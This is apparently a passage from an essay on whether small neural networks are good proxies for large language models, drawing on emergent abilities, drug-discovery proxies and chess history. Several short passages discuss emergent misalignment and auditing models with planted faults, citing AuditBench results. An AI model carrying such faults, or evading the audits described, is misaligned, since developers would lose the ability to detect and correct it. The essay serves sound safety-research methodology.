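The most direct objection to small networks is that they lack some abilities that larger ones have. Steinhardt gives the example of GPT-3 models translating text when given only a few examples in the prompt. Their score on a standard scale for translation quality rose from about 5 to 25 as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. By 2022 researchers had collected many such "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear suddenly as models grew.

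In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of completely correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so counting only perfect answers makes gradual improvement on each digit look like a sudden ability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, the group looked at 29 ways of scoring models, and the jumps disappeared under scores that treated small models more fairly.

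This shows that a small model may have part of an ability that a strict test misses, but not that anyone could have chosen the right score before seeing the large model. People often need the whole answer to be right, so the jump in score can matter in practice even if the underlying change is smooth.

Some mechanisms appear only above a certain network size, but that size can be small. Induction heads, for example, need two layers, and a two-layer transformer is still easy to study. Small networks can also improve suddenly during training. The network that learned to add on a clock did, but Nanda's group found that its clock mechanism had been growing gradually beforehand. Small networks are therefore a good place to study how gradual change can produce sudden improvement.

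Researchers can predict a large model's loss more reliably than its performance on particular tasks. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But when Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed earlier results in 2025, they found that task performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Charlie Snell and colleagues had more success in 2024 by fine-tuning small models on the task in question. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in smaller models, so the researchers could predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

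In emergent misalignment, too, the model size at which the effect appears depends on how researchers look for it, particularly on their training data. Researchers should therefore learn more from finding an effect in a small network than from failing to find it.

### Good proxies and cheap ones

Small networks are attractive partly because researchers can run many experiments on them. Drug companies gained the same advantage as testing became faster and cheaper. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that many of the tests were poor guides to what would work in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between a test's results and the truth by 0.1 can be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred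 times as many candidates.

To see why, suppose that each candidate has a true value and a test score, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between them is r, a candidate with score z has an expected true value of rz. We test n candidates and pick the one with the highest score, so

expected true value = r × (expected highest score among n)

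The highest of 10,000 scores averages about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate with true value at r = 0.3, the top scorer's expected true value is about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.51, but with r = 0.5 the top scorer's expected true value is about 1.25. The better test therefore gives a better expected result even if each use takes a hundred times the resources. The weaker test would need roughly 40,000 candidates to match it.

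Greydanus's nonlinear function is consistent with this. He selected it for its performance on one small dataset, and a function chosen that way should do less well on other datasets if performance on them correlates only moderately with performance on the small one.

For some questions, small networks are very good proxies. In 2025 Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained models on 25 different collections of text to see whether small models could show which collection was best for larger ones. Given two collections, models with 150 million parameters picked the one that was better for models with a billion parameters about 80% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

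1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. A correlation of 0.3 would give 60%, which isn't much better than guessing. However, the larger models here were only about seven times the size of the small ones, and the correlation may be weaker for a frontier model.

For other questions, nobody knows the correlation. Measuring how well planted faults predict a tool's success on natural ones, for example, would require many natural faults that researchers already understood. The AuditBench results are not encouraging, since tools that examine internal states helped with the easiest planted faults and slightly hurt with the hardest. In such cases, researchers may do better to spend the next year improving the proxy than running more experiments on it.

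Scannell and Bosley also suspected that once an animal test has led to effective drugs for a disease, companies need the test less, and the diseases still without effective drugs are the ones that lack good tests. If small networks follow the same pattern, their early successes will make them look more useful than they are for the questions still open.

### Chess, once called the fruit fly of AI

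In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence. Nathan Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2012) traces what happened next. Early researchers hoped that a program that played chess well would teach them about thinking in general. But tournaments rewarded only winning, and the surest way to win was to search huge numbers of positions, assuming that each side would choose its best move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining up to 200 million positions a second. People consider far fewer positions and choose them much more carefully, so the victory revealed little about how people play.

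John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that computer chess had developed as if geneticists after 1910 had bred fruit flies for racing. Morgan's group had also altered its flies to suit its work. But fly geneticists got credit for maps and mutants that others could use to study heredity, while chess programmers got credit for beating other programs. Chess could still serve as a model system. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, and researchers later found human chess concepts in its internal states.

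Research on small networks could go the same way. Interpretability researchers have published many studies of how networks do modular addition, and each new one can improve on the last without improving our understanding of language models. That work stayed relevant largely because other researchers looked for the same mechanism in models such as GPT-J and Llama, and reported that part of it was different. Research that starts with frontier models runs the same risk if researchers compete for the best score on a set of planted faults.

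### Shared models and stock centres

Several groups have released sets of trained networks that serve much the same purpose as the stock centres for flies. In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on their text in the same order. The release includes 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training. Yin and Steinhardt used these versions to watch attention heads change their role, without training any models themselves. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, provides more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

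Networks are much easier to share than flies, because copies are exact, cost almost nothing and need no upkeep. But some of what researchers find in a single trained network may be due to the random weights it started with. In 2025 another group retrained five of the smaller Pythia sizes from nine new random starts each. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar practice in biology, where researchers later reintroduce some of the variation they had removed from highly standardised animals, because uniform animals can be less representative.

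Stock centres can also keep an organism popular after better ones exist. The Encyclopedia lists twenty criteria that biologists use to choose an organism, including cost, training and previous use, and only some concern how well it represents anything else. Pythia's models are convenient, but they have not had the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so they are a poor choice for studying its effects.

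### Choosing by the type of question

To find out how networks do something, it usually makes sense to start with the smallest network that does it. The next step is to look for the mechanism in a language model, preferably by swapping or removing parts of the model. The mechanism will probably take a somewhat different form there. It also helps to train small networks of more than one design, since researchers using a single design would have found the clock method or the pizza method but not both. If a behaviour first turns up in a large model, researchers can try to reproduce it in a smaller one, as Turner's group did with emergent misalignment.

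A single small network can't show how the loss or the best learning rate changes with size, and the solvable networks have given the wrong rates of change for ordinary ones. Researchers therefore need to train networks of several sizes. They can fit a trend to these, predict the result for a larger network, and then train that network to check. The prediction can still fail if the trend breaks at a larger size, as it once did for the best learning rate. It is most trustworthy when the increase in size is small compared with the range already tested.

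To decide whether a model is safe to release, developers should test that model directly. Any other model would be a surrogate in Bolker's sense, like the monkeys that tolerated TGN1412, and testing it could miss a danger in the same way. Small networks can help developers decide which faults to look for, but their good behaviour is weak evidence that a larger model with different training will behave well. Further training can change a model's behaviour, so developers should repeat the tests afterwards.

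Researchers should first test new methods of analysis on small networks they already understand, because these tests take little compute and failures are easy to interpret. If a method passes, they should test it on large models in which they have planted faults in several ways, and then on models whose faults arose from realistic training. The results become less certain at each stage because researchers know less about the right answer. If the method then finds nothing wrong with a frontier model, that result is only as reassuring as the method's record of detecting the same kinds of fault.
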